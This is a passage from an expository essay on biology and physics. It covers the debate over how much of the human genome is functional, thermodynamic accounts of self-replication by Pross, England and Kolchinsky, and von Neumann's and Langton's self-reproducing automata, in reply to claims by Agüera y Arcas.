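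In the minimal cell's parent, one antitoxin gene was essential, but the cell could survive without the neighbouring toxin gene. The minimal cell has no copy of that toxin gene, yet disrupting the antitoxin gene still slows the cell's growth. Mushegian and colleagues suggest that the antitoxin protein may have another job besides counteracting the toxin.

Inserting DNA into one bacterial gene can also harm its neighbour, because adjacent genes often share a switch. Researchers detected this by comparing insertions that faced in opposite directions. For two genes of the minimal cell, survival depended on the direction of the insert, which suggests that the damage came at least partly from effects on nearby genes.

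### The dispute over the human genome

Researchers can't delete every stretch of a person's DNA to see what happens, so they often look for signs of activity instead. The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, mapped where cells copy DNA into RNA, where proteins that control genes attach to the DNA, and how cells package it. The consortium reported "biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". Only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and many biologists had thought most of the rest was junk.

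*On the Immortality of Television Sets* (Graur et al., 2013) replied with what amounts to a breakage argument. Every child is born with several dozen new mutations, so over millions of years mutations alter every part of the genome many times. If a change does harm, people who carry it tend to leave fewer descendants, and the original sequence survives. Biologists can therefore look for sequences that have changed less than expected between species. By this measure, selection preserves less than 10% of the human genome. If 80% is functional, at least 70% of the genome must have functions that no mutation ever damages. Graur and colleagues compared this to supposing that a television set left on and unattended would still work after a million years.

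In the same year, the evolutionary biologist W. Ford Doolittle asked what would happen if researchers applied ENCODE's methods to species with far more DNA than humans, such as the lungfish. If the number of "functional" elements rose with the amount of DNA, it would seem more likely that the methods were counting things biologists don't ordinarily call functions than that lungfish are far more complex than people.

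Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, blamed the dispute on confusion between two meanings of "function". A stretch of DNA may have a causal-role function of the kind Cummins described without having a selected-effect function, meaning an effect for which natural selection favoured it. They cited estimates that perhaps 90% of human DNA contributes nothing to fitness that depends on its sequence. Some of that DNA might still be useful as a spacer, in which case changing its letters would do no harm, but deleting it might.

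Mattick and Dinger (2013) defended ENCODE in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*. They argued that estimates of how much DNA is protected by selection rest on a circular assumption. Such estimates need a neutral standard for comparison, and researchers often get one by assuming that old transposons, pieces of DNA that once copied themselves around the genome, do nothing. They also argued that DNA controlling when genes switch on can change more freely than DNA coding for proteins. Both points could raise the estimated functional share above 10%, but neither shows that activity alone is evidence of function. ENCODE's later definition, in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, is narrower. It counts sequences that specify a molecular product or a biochemical activity with a mechanistic role in regulating genes or the genome.

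A few researchers have deleted large stretches of mammalian DNA. In 2004, Marcelo Nóbrega and colleagues bred mice that lacked one of two regions with no protein-coding genes, about 1.5 million and 0.8 million letters long. The mice lived, bred and grew normally. The deleted DNA could be junk, or some of it could have effects too small to see in a few cages of mice. Between them, the two regions contained more than a thousand short sequences that had stayed similar in humans and rodents, and selection may have preserved some of these for such small effects. If a deletion reduces the number of descendants by one in a thousand, an experiment on a hundred mice will almost certainly miss the effect, but selection can remove the deletion over many generations.

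Later work on other highly conserved sequences gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. In 2018, Diane Dickel and colleagues reported that mice lacking such sequences could live and breed, but closer examination showed that many had abnormal brains.

### How active is meaningless DNA?

ENCODE's figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much activity useless DNA would show. Let p be the share of the genome that is functional, and q the share of the non-functional DNA that is active anyway. If all functional DNA is active, the active share of the whole genome is

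A = p + (1 − p)q, so p = (A − q)/(1 − q).

ENCODE put A at 0.8, which is compatible with either side's estimate of p. If useless DNA were always silent, q would be 0 and p would be 0.8, but if q were 0.78, p would be only about 0.09.

Sean Eddy, a computational biologist, proposed putting a large amount of random DNA into human cells and looking for the activity that ENCODE had reported. In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states* (2024), Camellato, Brosh and colleagues tried a smaller version of this experiment in yeast and mouse cells. They took a human gene and its surroundings, about 101,000 letters of DNA, and wrote the sequence backwards. This kept the proportions of the four letters and most of the repetition, but destroyed the gene's instructions.

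In yeast, the backwards DNA was active almost everywhere, with about three times as many starting points for copying into RNA as typical yeast DNA of the same length. Some of these starting points could drive a working gene. When Camellato and colleagues placed a gene that yeast needs to grow without the nutrient histidine next to four of them, the yeast grew. In mouse stem cells, the backwards DNA was inactive. Background activity evidently depends on the kind of cell, though one sequence of this length may be too short to represent a mammalian genome.

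In *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026) used a machine-learning model to predict where copying into RNA begins across the whole human genome. The model predicted about 2.26 million starting points in the normal genome, 523,000 in a reversed one, and 101 when they shuffled all the letters across the genome. The estimate of background noise therefore depends heavily on how one makes the DNA meaningless, but it never exceeded about a quarter of the normal level, which suggests that noise cannot explain most of the copying.

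Members of the same group have also studied human cells containing about 35 million letters of DNA from thale cress, a small weed. Human cells did not evolve to read plant DNA, so it can stand in for random DNA. *The activity of "random" DNA supports the junk DNA model* (2025), a post on biochemist Larry Moran's blog Sandwalk, describes a New Scientist report of the early results. The plant's non-coding DNA had about 80% as many starting points per thousand letters as human non-coding DNA. Moran concluded that almost all the activity ENCODE had found was noise.

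Ganley, Adey and colleagues (2026) themselves drew a more cautious conclusion in *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome*, describing the activity in human DNA as "a mix of background noise and function". They reported that the plant DNA was copied into RNA more sparsely than human DNA, especially into RNA with the tail of repeated A's that cells add to most finished messages.

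The 80% measured in living cells is far higher than the model's prediction of at most a quarter. Part of the difference may come from the plant DNA's makeup, since the shuffling results show that the arrangement of neighbouring letters matters strongly. The 80% also leaves out coding DNA. Still, a measurement in real cells is stronger evidence than a model's prediction, so it seems too early to say that background noise is low.

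Even activity well above the background may not be functional. Cai (2026), in *“Dark” or “Junk”?*, explains that some kinds of mutation may happen more often than others and create extra starting points without selection. Copying may also be useful even when the resulting RNA is not, for instance because copying knocks proteins off the DNA.

### Designs that reduce the errors

Experiments meant to identify functions can miss a function or indicate one that isn't there, and the two errors need different remedies.

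| Error | Cause | Design that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Function missed | Another part does the same job | Remove both parts together |
| Function missed | The test never calls on the part | Test under many conditions |
| Function missed | The effect is too small to notice | Measure growth or health as well as survival, and compare sequences across species |
| Function wrongly found | The alteration also harms a neighbour | Put a working copy of the part somewhere else |
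| Function wrongly found | Activity arises by chance | Compare with random DNA |
| Function wrongly described | The remaining parts misbehave | Substitute something that does only the supposed job |
| Function wrongly described | Many tasks share one operation | Make the system perform that operation alone |

Putting a part back is a useful check, but it doesn't solve Gregory's problem. The radio stops howling when the resistor is put back, whatever the resistor is for. Substitution is a better test. If the resistor's only job was to prevent howling, reducing the amplification elsewhere in the circuit should restore the radio completely. If its job was to set a voltage, the howl may stop but the sound may still be distorted. The equivalent test for the toxin and antitoxin is to delete both genes. If the cell then thrives, it needed the antitoxin only to restrain the toxin.

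Jonas and Kording suggested making the microprocessor repeat a single arithmetic operation, so that a damaged transistor would affect a known task. They also thought a better theory would help, since someone who knew that processors contain adders could look for them. Neither remedy is easy to apply to a brain, where almost any behaviour uses many operations at once.

Experiments designed to miss fewer functions also tend to report more false ones. Suppose a gene has no effect on growth, and a laboratory tests it under 1,000 conditions with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each time. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Repeating the test whenever it gives a positive result will remove most of these false alarms. Graur and colleagues made a related complaint about ENCODE, saying it had favoured detecting as many functional sites as possible over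 excluding sites with no function.

Repeating an experiment doesn't rule out real effects that have nothing to do with what the gene is for. For example, a cell may take in a poison through a protein that normally imports a nutrient, so deleting the protein's gene helps the cell survive the poison. The result would hold up every time, but nobody would conclude that the gene was for letting in poison.

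## Does the second law favour things that copy themselves?

Agüera y Arcas took the idea of dynamic stability from the chemist Addy Pross, who contrasts it with the stability of things that resist decay, such as statues. The sequence of letters in a bacterium's DNA is dynamically stable because cells keep copying it, even though each DNA molecule is fragile. In the Antikythera text, Agüera y Arcas groups statues with soap bubbles, which burst much sooner but also can only deteriorate.

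Pross's full name for lasting by being copied is "dynamic kinetic stability". It is dynamic because new material keeps replacing old, and kinetic because it depends on how fast reactions go, which is separate from how much energy they release. In *The origin of life* (2013), Pross and Robert Pascal applied the term only to replicating systems and added the condition that replicators must revert to their building blocks much more slowly than they form. Meeting this condition requires a continual supply of energy-rich building blocks, which keeps the system far from equilibrium.

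### A fragile molecule and a durable statue

Let n be the number of copies of something, g the number of new copies that each one makes per day, and δ the rate at which each one decays. If both rates stay fixed, the average number after t days is

n(t) = n(0) e^((g − δ)t).

If 100 molecules each last one day on average (δ = 1) and make 1.1 copies a day, the chance that any particular one survives 100 days is e^(−100), or about one in 10^43. But there should be about 100 × e^10, or 2.2 million, molecules of the same kind by then.

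If 100 statues last 10,000 years on average and never make copies, all of them will almost certainly still be standing after 100 days. After 100,000 years the expected number is 100 × e^(−10), or about 0.0045, so there are probably none left.

The molecules' advantage depends on their being copied slightly faster than they decay. If each made 0.9 copies a day instead of 1.1, the expected number after 100 days would be 0.0045, and they would have done as badly as the statues in a tiny fraction of the time. The molecules also need a supply of building blocks, which statues don't. No population can keep growing exponentially, and as the building blocks run short, copying slows until it only just replaces the molecules that decay. If the supply then stops, a population of a million falls to about one molecule in two weeks.

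When two replicators share the same food, the slower copier can outlast the faster one if it decays slowly enough. Let F be the amount of food, with F = 1 when it is plentiful. Suppose a fast replicator makes 2F copies a day and decays at a rate of 1.5 a day, while a slow one makes F copies a day and decays at a rate of 0.3. The fast one needs F to be at least 0.75 to maintain its numbers, but the slow one needs only 0.3. The slow replicator therefore keeps multiplying until it has brought the food down to 0.3. At that level the fast one makes only 0.6 copies a day, less than its decay rate of 1.5, so it dies out. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* (2017) makes the general point that success depends on the balance between the rates at which replicators form and break down.

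This arithmetic doesn't involve energy or entropy. To connect it to the second law, someone had to show that copying and decay rates are related to heat.

### England's bound

The best-known attempt is by the physicist Jeremy England, then at MIT. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), he derived a minimum for the heat that a replicator must release when it copies itself.

He started from the fact that the laws governing atoms work equally well in both directions. If a system in surroundings at temperature T can go from one exact arrangement of atoms, i, to another, j, it can also go back. The two probabilities are related by

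P(i→j) / P(j→i) = e^(Q/kT),

where Q is the heat released in going from i to j and k is Boltzmann's constant. A change that releases 10 kT of heat, for example, is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

Nobody can track the exact arrangement of atoms in a bacterium, so England sorted the possible arrangements into groups. Group I contains every arrangement with one replicator and the ingredients for another, and group II contains those with two replicators. In the 2012 preprint, he imagined showing every arrangement to a microbiologist, who would say how many healthy *E. coli* each one contained.

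Averaging over all the routes from group I to group II gives

⟨Q⟩/kT + ΔS ≥ ln [P(I→II) / P(II→I)].

Here ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat released and ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, in units of k. The earlier equality becomes an inequality because different routes can release different amounts of heat.

Over a short time τ, the chance that a replicator makes a copy is about gτ, and the chance that the new copy turns back into its ingredients is about δτ. The τ cancels, leaving England's bound:

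⟨Q⟩/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ).

So a replicator that copies itself quickly and rarely decays has to produce more entropy per copy. But δ has a narrower meaning here than it had for the molecules and statues, because it covers only decay back into the exact ingredients the copy was made from.

England applied the bound to an RNA molecule that researchers had evolved to copy itself by joining two pieces of RNA. It doubled in about an hour, and he took the half-life of the bond it formed to be four years. He calculated that copying had to release at least 7 kilocalories per mole of copies (at body temperature the arithmetic gives about 6.4). The reaction releases around 10. DNA's equivalent bond lasts some 30 million years, so copying DNA at the same speed would have to release at least 16. With the energy from the same reaction, the formula allows DNA to double at most once every two or three years.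 England thought this might help explain why RNA replicators came before DNA, as many biologists suspect.

For *E. coli*, he needed the probability that a newly made bacterium would turn back into food. He argued that this must be even less likely than water breaking all 1.6 billion of the bacterium's peptide bonds, the links in its proteins, within the 20 minutes it takes to divide. One such bond lasts about 600 years. From this he calculated the minimum heat the cell must produce, and found that it actually produces at most about six times that amount, according to MIT News. The preprint had put the figure at less than three.

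### What the bound leaves open

In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) accepted England's method but argued that his bound doesn't relate heat to the rates at which real populations grow and die.

Suppose a molecule X copies itself from an ingredient A, so that X + A becomes 2X, and suppose X can also turn back into A unaided. Copying and unaided formation both turn one A into one X, so they release the same free energy. Copying must therefore outpace its reverse by the same factor, say 1,000, by which unaided formation outpaces unaided decay. So if X disappears mainly through unaided decay, it must appear mainly through unaided formation, and it is hardly a replicator. England's formula assumes that a replicator both copies itself and decays into its original ingredients at fixed rates per individual. Kolchinsky concluded that nothing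 can do both.

The contradiction doesn't arise for real replicators, because they decay into something other than their original ingredients. When water breaks a strand of RNA, the pieces lack the energy-rich chemical group that the ingredients had, so this reaction is not the reverse of copying, and its rate places no limit on the heat that copying must release. England assumed that true reversal would be slower than breakage. But true reversal of RNA copying uses pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, and when pyrophosphate is plentiful, researchers have seen reversal take as little as a minute per letter, whereas England estimated four years for breakage by water. His comparison of RNA and DNA relies on the same assumption, so it is also in doubt.

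The figure for *E. coli* changes even more. Bacteria die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, and nobody has seen one die by having all its peptide bonds broken at once. With the observed death rate in the bound, the minimum is −ln(0.0005), or 7.6 kT, which is less than a cell gets from one molecule of ATP. *E. coli* produces about 40 billion times as much entropy as this minimum.

None of this affects the inequality for going from group I to group II, because it holds for any two groups of arrangements. It still implies that making a bacterium from food must produce a great deal of entropy if the reverse is extremely unlikely. But it is of very little help in predicting which of two bacteria will leave more descendants.

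### Dissipative adaptation

England later proposed a broader idea, which he called dissipative adaptation, that doesn't need replicators. When something keeps shaking or pushing a jumble of particles, a group of them occasionally absorbs enough energy to change into a shape it could not otherwise have reached. If the group then loses the energy as heat, it can't easily change back. Over time, the particles may end up in shapes with a history of absorbing energy well. England told Quanta Magazine that matter is often "spontaneously beaten into shapes that are good at absorbing work" from changing surroundings. Such shapes can look adapted without being copied from earlier ones, and the article gives sand ripples as an example. On this view, Darwinian evolution is the special case in which the shapes also copy themselves.

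Most tests have been simulations. In 2017, Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England simulated particles that could form and break bonds while a force pushed them back and forth at a regular rhythm. The particles tended to form structures that resonated with the force, and the extra energy they absorbed helped to stabilise those structures. Dissipative adaptation predicts this result, but its proponents designed the model.

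In a later experiment, reported in 2021, Pavel Chvykov, England and colleagues confined small robots with flapping arms inside a ring. The robots repeatedly settled into a few orderly patterns of movement. The patterns that lasted were those in which the robots' motion caused the least random jostling, a property the researchers called low rattling. This supports the idea that constant driving can favour some arrangements over others. But low rattling is different from high energy absorption, so the experiment doesn't show that matter generally moves toward whatever arrangement dissipates the most energy.

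Some researchers do believe in such a general tendency, under the name of maximum entropy production. Pross and Pascal (2017), in *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the logic of biological evolution*, argued against it with a simulation. An energy-rich chemical R flows into a vessel at a steady rate. After a while they add a trace of A, which copies itself by consuming R, and later a trace of B, which copies itself by consuming A. Their rate constants give these steady states, with concentrations in moles per litre:

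| Contents | R | A | B | R consumed by A per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R and A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.008 |
| R, A and B | 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.067 | 0.004 |

When B arrives, the system becomes more complex and the flow of energy through A halves. B also stays, and the system never returns to its earlier state. Pross and Pascal concluded that persistence and energy dissipation can move in opposite directions.

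Their conclusion needs a qualification. R also breaks down without A, and in all three steady states the vessel uses up R as fast as it flows in, at 0.01 moles per litre per minute. If both routes end in the same waste, the vessel as a whole gives off heat at the same rate in all three. The simulation therefore shows that replicators can take over without increasing total dissipation, which is still a problem for the view that dissipation drives their evolution.

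Pross and Pascal also pointed out that cells convert food into new cell material with high yields. If selection favoured dissipation for its own sake, we would expect cells to burn their sugar and build as little as possible.

### Replicators that need fuel

Sijbren Otto's group at the University of Groningen has tested Pross's idea. In *Chemical Fueling Enables Molecular Complexification of Self-Replicators*, Yang, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) used a small molecule that links with others of its kind to form rings. Rings of the same size stack into fibres, which grow as more rings of that size join their ends. Shaking the liquid breaks the fibres, which creates more ends, so the fibres multiply. Rings of three molecules compete with rings of six for the same building block.

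Without fuel, the three-rings outcompete the six-rings. Their fibres break more easily, so they have more ends and grow faster. Yang and colleagues then pumped in two chemicals at once, one that links the building blocks into rings and one that breaks the rings apart. The chemical that breaks rings attacks the ends of fibres, so having more ends now made the three-rings break down quickly too. The six-rings' share of the building blocks rose from 30% to 60–70% in 16 hours. It stayed there for the next ten hours, while the pumps delivered a total of 13 molecules of each fuel per building block. After the researchers stopped supplying the linking chemical, the three-rings took over again within days.

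The slow replicator won because it was harder to destroy, just as in the example with shared food. It's less certain that it was also less thermodynamically stable than the fast one. When the researchers left both kinds of fibre together without fuel, the three-rings grew while the six-rings shrank, which suggests that the three-rings are more stable. But in a control experiment without shaking, the six-rings shrank only slightly, and the researchers wrote in the 2021 paper that it was difficult to draw a firm conclusion. The group was less cautious in *Simultaneous Formation of a Foldamer and a Self-Replicator by Out-of-Equilibrium Dynamic Covalent Chemistry* (2024), which describes the six-ring replicator as "thermodynamically less stable".

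*A chemically fuelled self-replicator* (2019) reported an earlier experiment in which a continuous supply of fuel maintained a high-energy replicator. The Groningen work added a competitor that would otherwise have won. *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* (2024), a review of how origin-of-life researchers use evolutionary language, describes Otto's system as perhaps the clearest case where that language is used coherently. However, a ring of six identical units has no sequence that could mutate, so the fibres can compete but can hardly evolve.

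In 1967, Donald Mills, Roy Peterson and Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it, and repeatedly moved a little of the mixture into a fresh tube. They gradually shortened the time between transfers, which favoured RNA that the enzyme could copy quickly. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83% of its length, including the genes it needed to infect bacteria.

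More recent experiments have avoided this collapse into simplicity. In a study reported in 2022, Ryo Mizuuchi, Taro Furubayashi and Norikazu Ichihashi took an RNA that carries the gene for its own copying enzyme and enclosed it in tiny droplets with the machinery to make that enzyme. Over 240 rounds of copying, one original RNA gave rise to five coexisting lineages. Three could make the enzyme, and the other two were parasites that depended on enzymes made by others.

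In 2024, Nikolaos Papastavrou, David Horning and Gerald Joyce used an RNA, rather than a protein enzyme, for the copying itself. It copied a small RNA that cuts RNA strands. When the copying was too inaccurate, over successive rounds the small RNA lost its ability to cut. With a more accurate copier, it kept the ability, and fitter variants appeared. *Darwinian Evolution of Self-Replicating DNA in a Synthetic Protocell* (2024) reports that a DNA molecule encoding two of a virus's copying proteins gained advantageous mutations within ten rounds inside artificial membranes.

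In all of these experiments, researchers started with molecules taken from life or refined in the lab, and they supplied whatever the molecules could not make. The experiments show what happens to replicators once they exist, but not how likely the first ones were to form.

### Is selection the second law?

Agüera y Arcas bases his claim that Darwinian selection is "equivalent to the Second Law" on a passage from Pross. Pross wrote that the second law governs changes from less stable to more stable forms, among replicators as well as in ordinary chemistry.

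Pross's own position in 2017 was more guarded. He and Pascal called the second law an "inescapable constraint" on life, but they said the driving force was the power of exponential growth. They described the rule that replicators follow as an *analogue* of the second law. The second law determines the direction of a chemical reaction, but the rate depends on the energy barriers along the way. The energies of two possible products therefore often don't determine which one forms, because the faster route may lead to the less stable product.

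The total entropy of Otto's flask and its surroundings rises when the six-rings take over and rises again when the three-rings return. Both results are consistent with the second law, so the law alone can't explain why one replicator dominated on the first day and the other dominated later. Explaining that requires knowing how fast each kind of fibre grows and breaks under each set of conditions.

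Copying doesn't always lead to selection. Short strands of DNA or RNA that copy themselves by acting as templates tend to stick to their own copies, which stops both from being used again. The growth rate is then roughly proportional to the square root of the number of strands, so four times as many strands produce only about twice as many copies in the same time. This gives rarer replicators an advantage, so the less efficient of two competitors can survive indefinitely, even though both have plenty of free energy and obey the second law.

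Whether selection can happen depends on thermodynamics. Near equilibrium, a molecule that speeds up its own formation also speeds up the reverse reaction, so copying itself well brings little lasting advantage. *Light‐Driven Competitive Selection in a Protein‐Catalyzed Dissipative Peptide Replication* (2026) states that effective selection is favoured only far from equilibrium. Pross and Pascal estimated that, at around room temperature, replicators with generations of between one second and 100 years need a barrier against falling apart of about 100 kilojoules per mole. By their estimate, forming such molecules irreversibly takes an energy source of at least 150 kilojoules per mole, which is about what visible light provides.

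For a gas in a box, a physicist can calculate the entropy of every possible state and predict which one the gas will end up in, whatever route it takes. Nobody can do this for dynamic stability, because the result depends on the surroundings and on accidents along the way. Pascal, Pross and John Sutherland conceded in *Towards an evolutionary theory of the origin of life based on kinetics and thermodynamics* (2013) that the concept does not "allow any prediction of the result of this selection process".

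Pross's best reply is that selection and the second law are both instances of a more general rule, which Pross and Pascal call the persistence principle: systems tend to change until they reach states in which they change less. In an isolated box, this leads to equilibrium, and among well-fed replicators it leads to populations that are hard to displace. This is a reasonable way to connect physics and biology, and it explains why selection can look like a law of nature. But two rules can be special cases of a third without being equivalent to each other. The principle also risks being circular, since it could mean only that whatever lasts, lasts. Adding measured rates avoids this, as in Yang and colleagues' model, which reproduced the six-rings' takeover, but the rates then provide most of the explanation.

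England could reply that thermodynamics still affects which replicators succeed. A replicator can't compete if making a copy takes more free energy than the available food can supply, however good its design. And if dissipative adaptation is right, the energy a system has absorbed in the past affects which shapes it is likely to take, even before anything copies itself. Both points are fair, though Kolchinsky's argument greatly weakens the first as a way of ranking actual replicators. England's own wording was also modest, since he only hoped in the preprint that later work would clarify the "physical constraints obeyed by natural selection".

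So the book's claim is true only if "more stable" means something like "more likely to be around later". Selection and the second law then both imply that more stable forms come to predominate, but only because of how "stable" is defined. The second law permits replicators and sets a minimum dissipation for making them. Which replicators predominate depends on differences in copying and decay rates, which the law mostly does not determine.

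### Does lasting amount to having a purpose?

Even if physics favoured whatever is dynamically stable, it wouldn't follow that such things have purposes. *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?* (2021) gives a waterfall as a physical example of dynamic kinetic stability, since it keeps its form for as long as water flows over the edge. Few people would say that the water falls in order to keep the waterfall going. Pross and Pascal's 2013 definition excludes waterfalls because they don't replicate, but it isn't obvious why copying should create a purpose if continual renewal doesn't.

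One possible answer is that copying allows a trait to explain its own presence. Six-ring fibres are tough, and in a fuelled flask their toughness is part of the reason there are so many of them. A waterfall doesn't outlast competitors because of any feature of its own, so the fibres have a better claim to a function. This account also separates the fibres' functional traits from incidental ones. Yang and colleagues found that six-rings speed up a certain chemical reaction more than three-rings do. That ability didn't help the six-rings become numerous, so on this account it isn't what they are for, even though a chemist might find it the most useful thing about them.

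As with the breakage test, the result depends on which system one chooses. Someone counting six-rings would see a success followed by a collapse, but would see no change if they counted building blocks, since the same molecules were in one ring or another throughout. England made this point about replication in general, writing that the "self" in self-replication appears only once an observer has defined a pattern of interest.

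Spiegelman's RNA raises a different problem. It lost the genes for infecting bacteria and building a protective coat, and as a result it was copied faster. Judged by persistence in the test tube, this was an improvement, and the lost genes had been a burden. A virologist would more naturally say the virus had been ruined. We can't choose between these descriptions from the copying rate alone.

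## Does self-copying require computation?

Spiegelman's RNA didn't have to make the enzyme that copied it, because the researchers kept supplying more. A bacterium has to make its own copying machinery as well as copy its genes, and Agüera y Arcas thinks this takes a computer. He told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that he believes von Neumann essentially proved that "in order to replicate, you need to be a computer". But von Neumann proved only that one particular design for a self-copying machine would work.

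### A machine that builds itself

A machine that builds a copy of itself from a plan must also give the copy a plan. If the plan had to include a plan of itself, that plan would have to include another, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by using a single plan in two ways.

His design has three units, which *From Idea to Reality* describes as a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit. Call them A, B and C, and write φ(X) for a tape that describes some machine X. Given φ(X), A builds X and B makes a second copy of the tape, while C coordinates the two. So

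A + B + C, given φ(X), produces X and φ(X).

X can be any machine that the tape can describe. If X is A + B + C, then

A + B + C, given φ(A + B + C), produces a copy of itself and a copy of φ(A + B + C).

The tape doesn't need to describe itself, because B duplicates it mark by mark without interpreting it.

In the Antikythera text, Agüera y Arcas matches these parts to a living cell. DNA is the tape, the ribosome is A, and DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, is B. A ribosome works from an RNA copy of a gene, adding one amino acid to a growing protein for each group of three letters. CGA, for example, adds arginine, and UAG ends the protein. The match is good but inexact, because a ribosome makes only proteins, and a cell also needs membranes and much else. Agüera y Arcas says in a note that he used "a bit of poetic license", since the ribosome is only one part of a larger machine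 A.

Von Neumann worked out the details in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state at the same time, each according to its own state and those of its neighbours. Each of his cells had 29 possible states. He died in 1957 without finishing the design. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili produced the first implementation in 1994, adding three states so that signals could cross.

Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes a machine that uses its tape in both of the ways von Neumann described. The machine first copies the tape one mark at a time, writing a 1 wherever it finds a 1. It then reads the tape again in groups of five marks, which now serve as instructions. The group 10101 moves the writing arm up, 10011 moves it down, and most other groups specify the state of a cell in the new machine.

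The machine's body has 6,329 cells, and the tape that describes it has 145,315, about 23 times as many. One full cycle of reproduction takes about 63 billion steps. Agüera y Arcas, in *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, writes that the machine built a clone of itself on a computer screen in 1994. But according to Pesavento's paper, a full copy would have taken too long for the accompanying demonstration, so the machine built a small loop instead, in 449,127 steps. At 1,000 steps a second, a full copy would have taken two years. Golly, a free program for running cellular automata, includes the 1994 machine and can now run a full cycle in minutes by reusing its results for patterns that recur.

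### Enough for copying, or necessary for it?

Von Neumann proved that a machine built this way can copy itself, but not that open-ended evolution needs something like it or that all self-copying requires this design. According to Pesavento, von Neumann even pointed out that a universal constructor, a machine that can build anything a tape can describe, doesn't need to contain a Turing machine.

Von Neumann was mainly interested in evolution. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that factories ordinarily make things simpler than themselves, and that he was looking for the threshold of complexity at which machines could reproduce and perhaps also become more complex. His design allows this because the tape can describe extra machinery, D, that plays no part in copying. If an error changes the description of D, B will copy the error, and the offspring will have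 the new D and pass it on. The machine's descendants can inherit any change to D as long as A, B and C still work.

This is a good reason to think that a separate description helps evolution, but it doesn't prove that evolution needs one. All known cells have such a description, but they also share a common ancestor, so they count as only one example. Having the design isn't enough for evolution either. Pesavento thought von Neumann's machines were poor models of living things, partly because they can't tolerate faults. Almost any disturbance breaks them, so there are few working variants for selection to act on.

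### Copying without a program

Some things copy themselves without a description of themselves. For example, if a growing salt crystal breaks, each piece can keep growing, and Agüera y Arcas accepts that this is a trivial kind of reproduction.

Templates can do something similar with a sequence. In 1986, the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski reported that a strand of DNA six letters long, CCGCGG, could copy itself without enzymes. C pairs with G, so the strand holds the shorter pieces CCG and CGG end to end while a chemical in the solution helps join them. Paired strands run in opposite directions, so the new strand also reads CCGCGG. A six-letter strand is too short to contain a constructor, a copier or a description of either.

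In an autocatalytic set, the molecules speed up one another's formation. Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce reported an example in 2009: two RNA enzymes that each made the other by joining two smaller pieces, so the pair multiplied even though neither enzyme copied itself. Agüera y Arcas discusses loops of reactions in undersea vents that might have kept themselves going in a similar way before genes existed.

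One could object that crystals and templates don't copy *themselves*, because the surrounding chemistry does the copying. Langton (1984) addressed this objection in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*. Under one simple rule, a single "on" cell soon gives rise to five separate "on" cells, but the rule does all the copying. Other researchers had excluded such cases by requiring a true self-copier to be a universal constructor. Langton replied that this would also exclude every natural organism, since nobody had shown that any of them could build everything. He thought it very unlikely that the first self-replicating molecules could either. He proposed instead that the parent should be mainly responsible for making the copy, though it may use the physics around it.

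Langton then designed a loop that meets this standard and fits into a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells. Eight signals circulate inside it. Six of them each extend an arm by one cell, and the other two together turn the arm left. Each time the signals go round, they build one side and one corner of a new loop. After four trips the arm runs into itself, and the signals that collide there separate the two loops. The copy is complete after 151 steps. Although the loop can build only more loops, it uses its instructions in two ways, as von Neumann's machine does. It carries them out at the end of the arm and duplicates them, unread, at the junction where the arm leaves the loop.

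| Replicator | Does it follow coded instructions? | Can it pass on new variations? |
|---|---|---|
| Salt crystal | No | Hardly any |
| Template strand | No | Yes, changes in its sequence |
| Autocatalytic set | No | A few, such as gaining a member |
| Langton's loop | Yes | Hardly any |
| Living cell | Yes | Yes, a vast range |

Langton's loop follows a program but barely evolves. Template strands can evolve without a program, as Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce's RNA did once it had a good enough copier. Template copying may still limit evolution in the long run, because an RNA molecule usually has to fold tightly to act as an enzyme, and a tightly folded strand is hard to copy. A cell avoids this conflict by keeping its description in DNA and leaving most of the other work to proteins.

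Agüera y Arcas is more cautious on this point in the Antikythera text than in the interview. He says that RNA could replicate without proteins and that metabolic loops could spread without genes. He describes the earliest stage of his experiment with random programs as "more akin to a simple chemical reaction than to any real computation". Looping programs appeared later and brought what he calls "an enormous upgrade in evolvability". So the best version of his view is probably that computation made copying open-ended.

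That version is plausible, but it weakens the link between computation and purpose. If a trait gets its function by helping its bearer multiply, then the toughness of Otto's six-ring fibres already had a function, even though nothing in the flask was following a program. Purpose would then depend on copying, and computation would only allow a greater variety of purposes.

### The cost of erasing a bit

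Agüera y Arcas also connects computation to the second law. He argues that computing uses free energy, and that life must draw power and give off heat for the same reason. The best-known result behind this idea is Landauer's limit, the least heat a device must release when it erases one bit of information. The IBM physicist Rolf Landauer proposed it in 1961.

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a device resets it to 0 either way. Two possible states have become one, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so the device must release heat of at least

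Q = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, resetting a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 releases at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. If the cell is nine times as likely to hold 0 as 1, the minimum is less than half as much, because resetting it removes less uncertainty.

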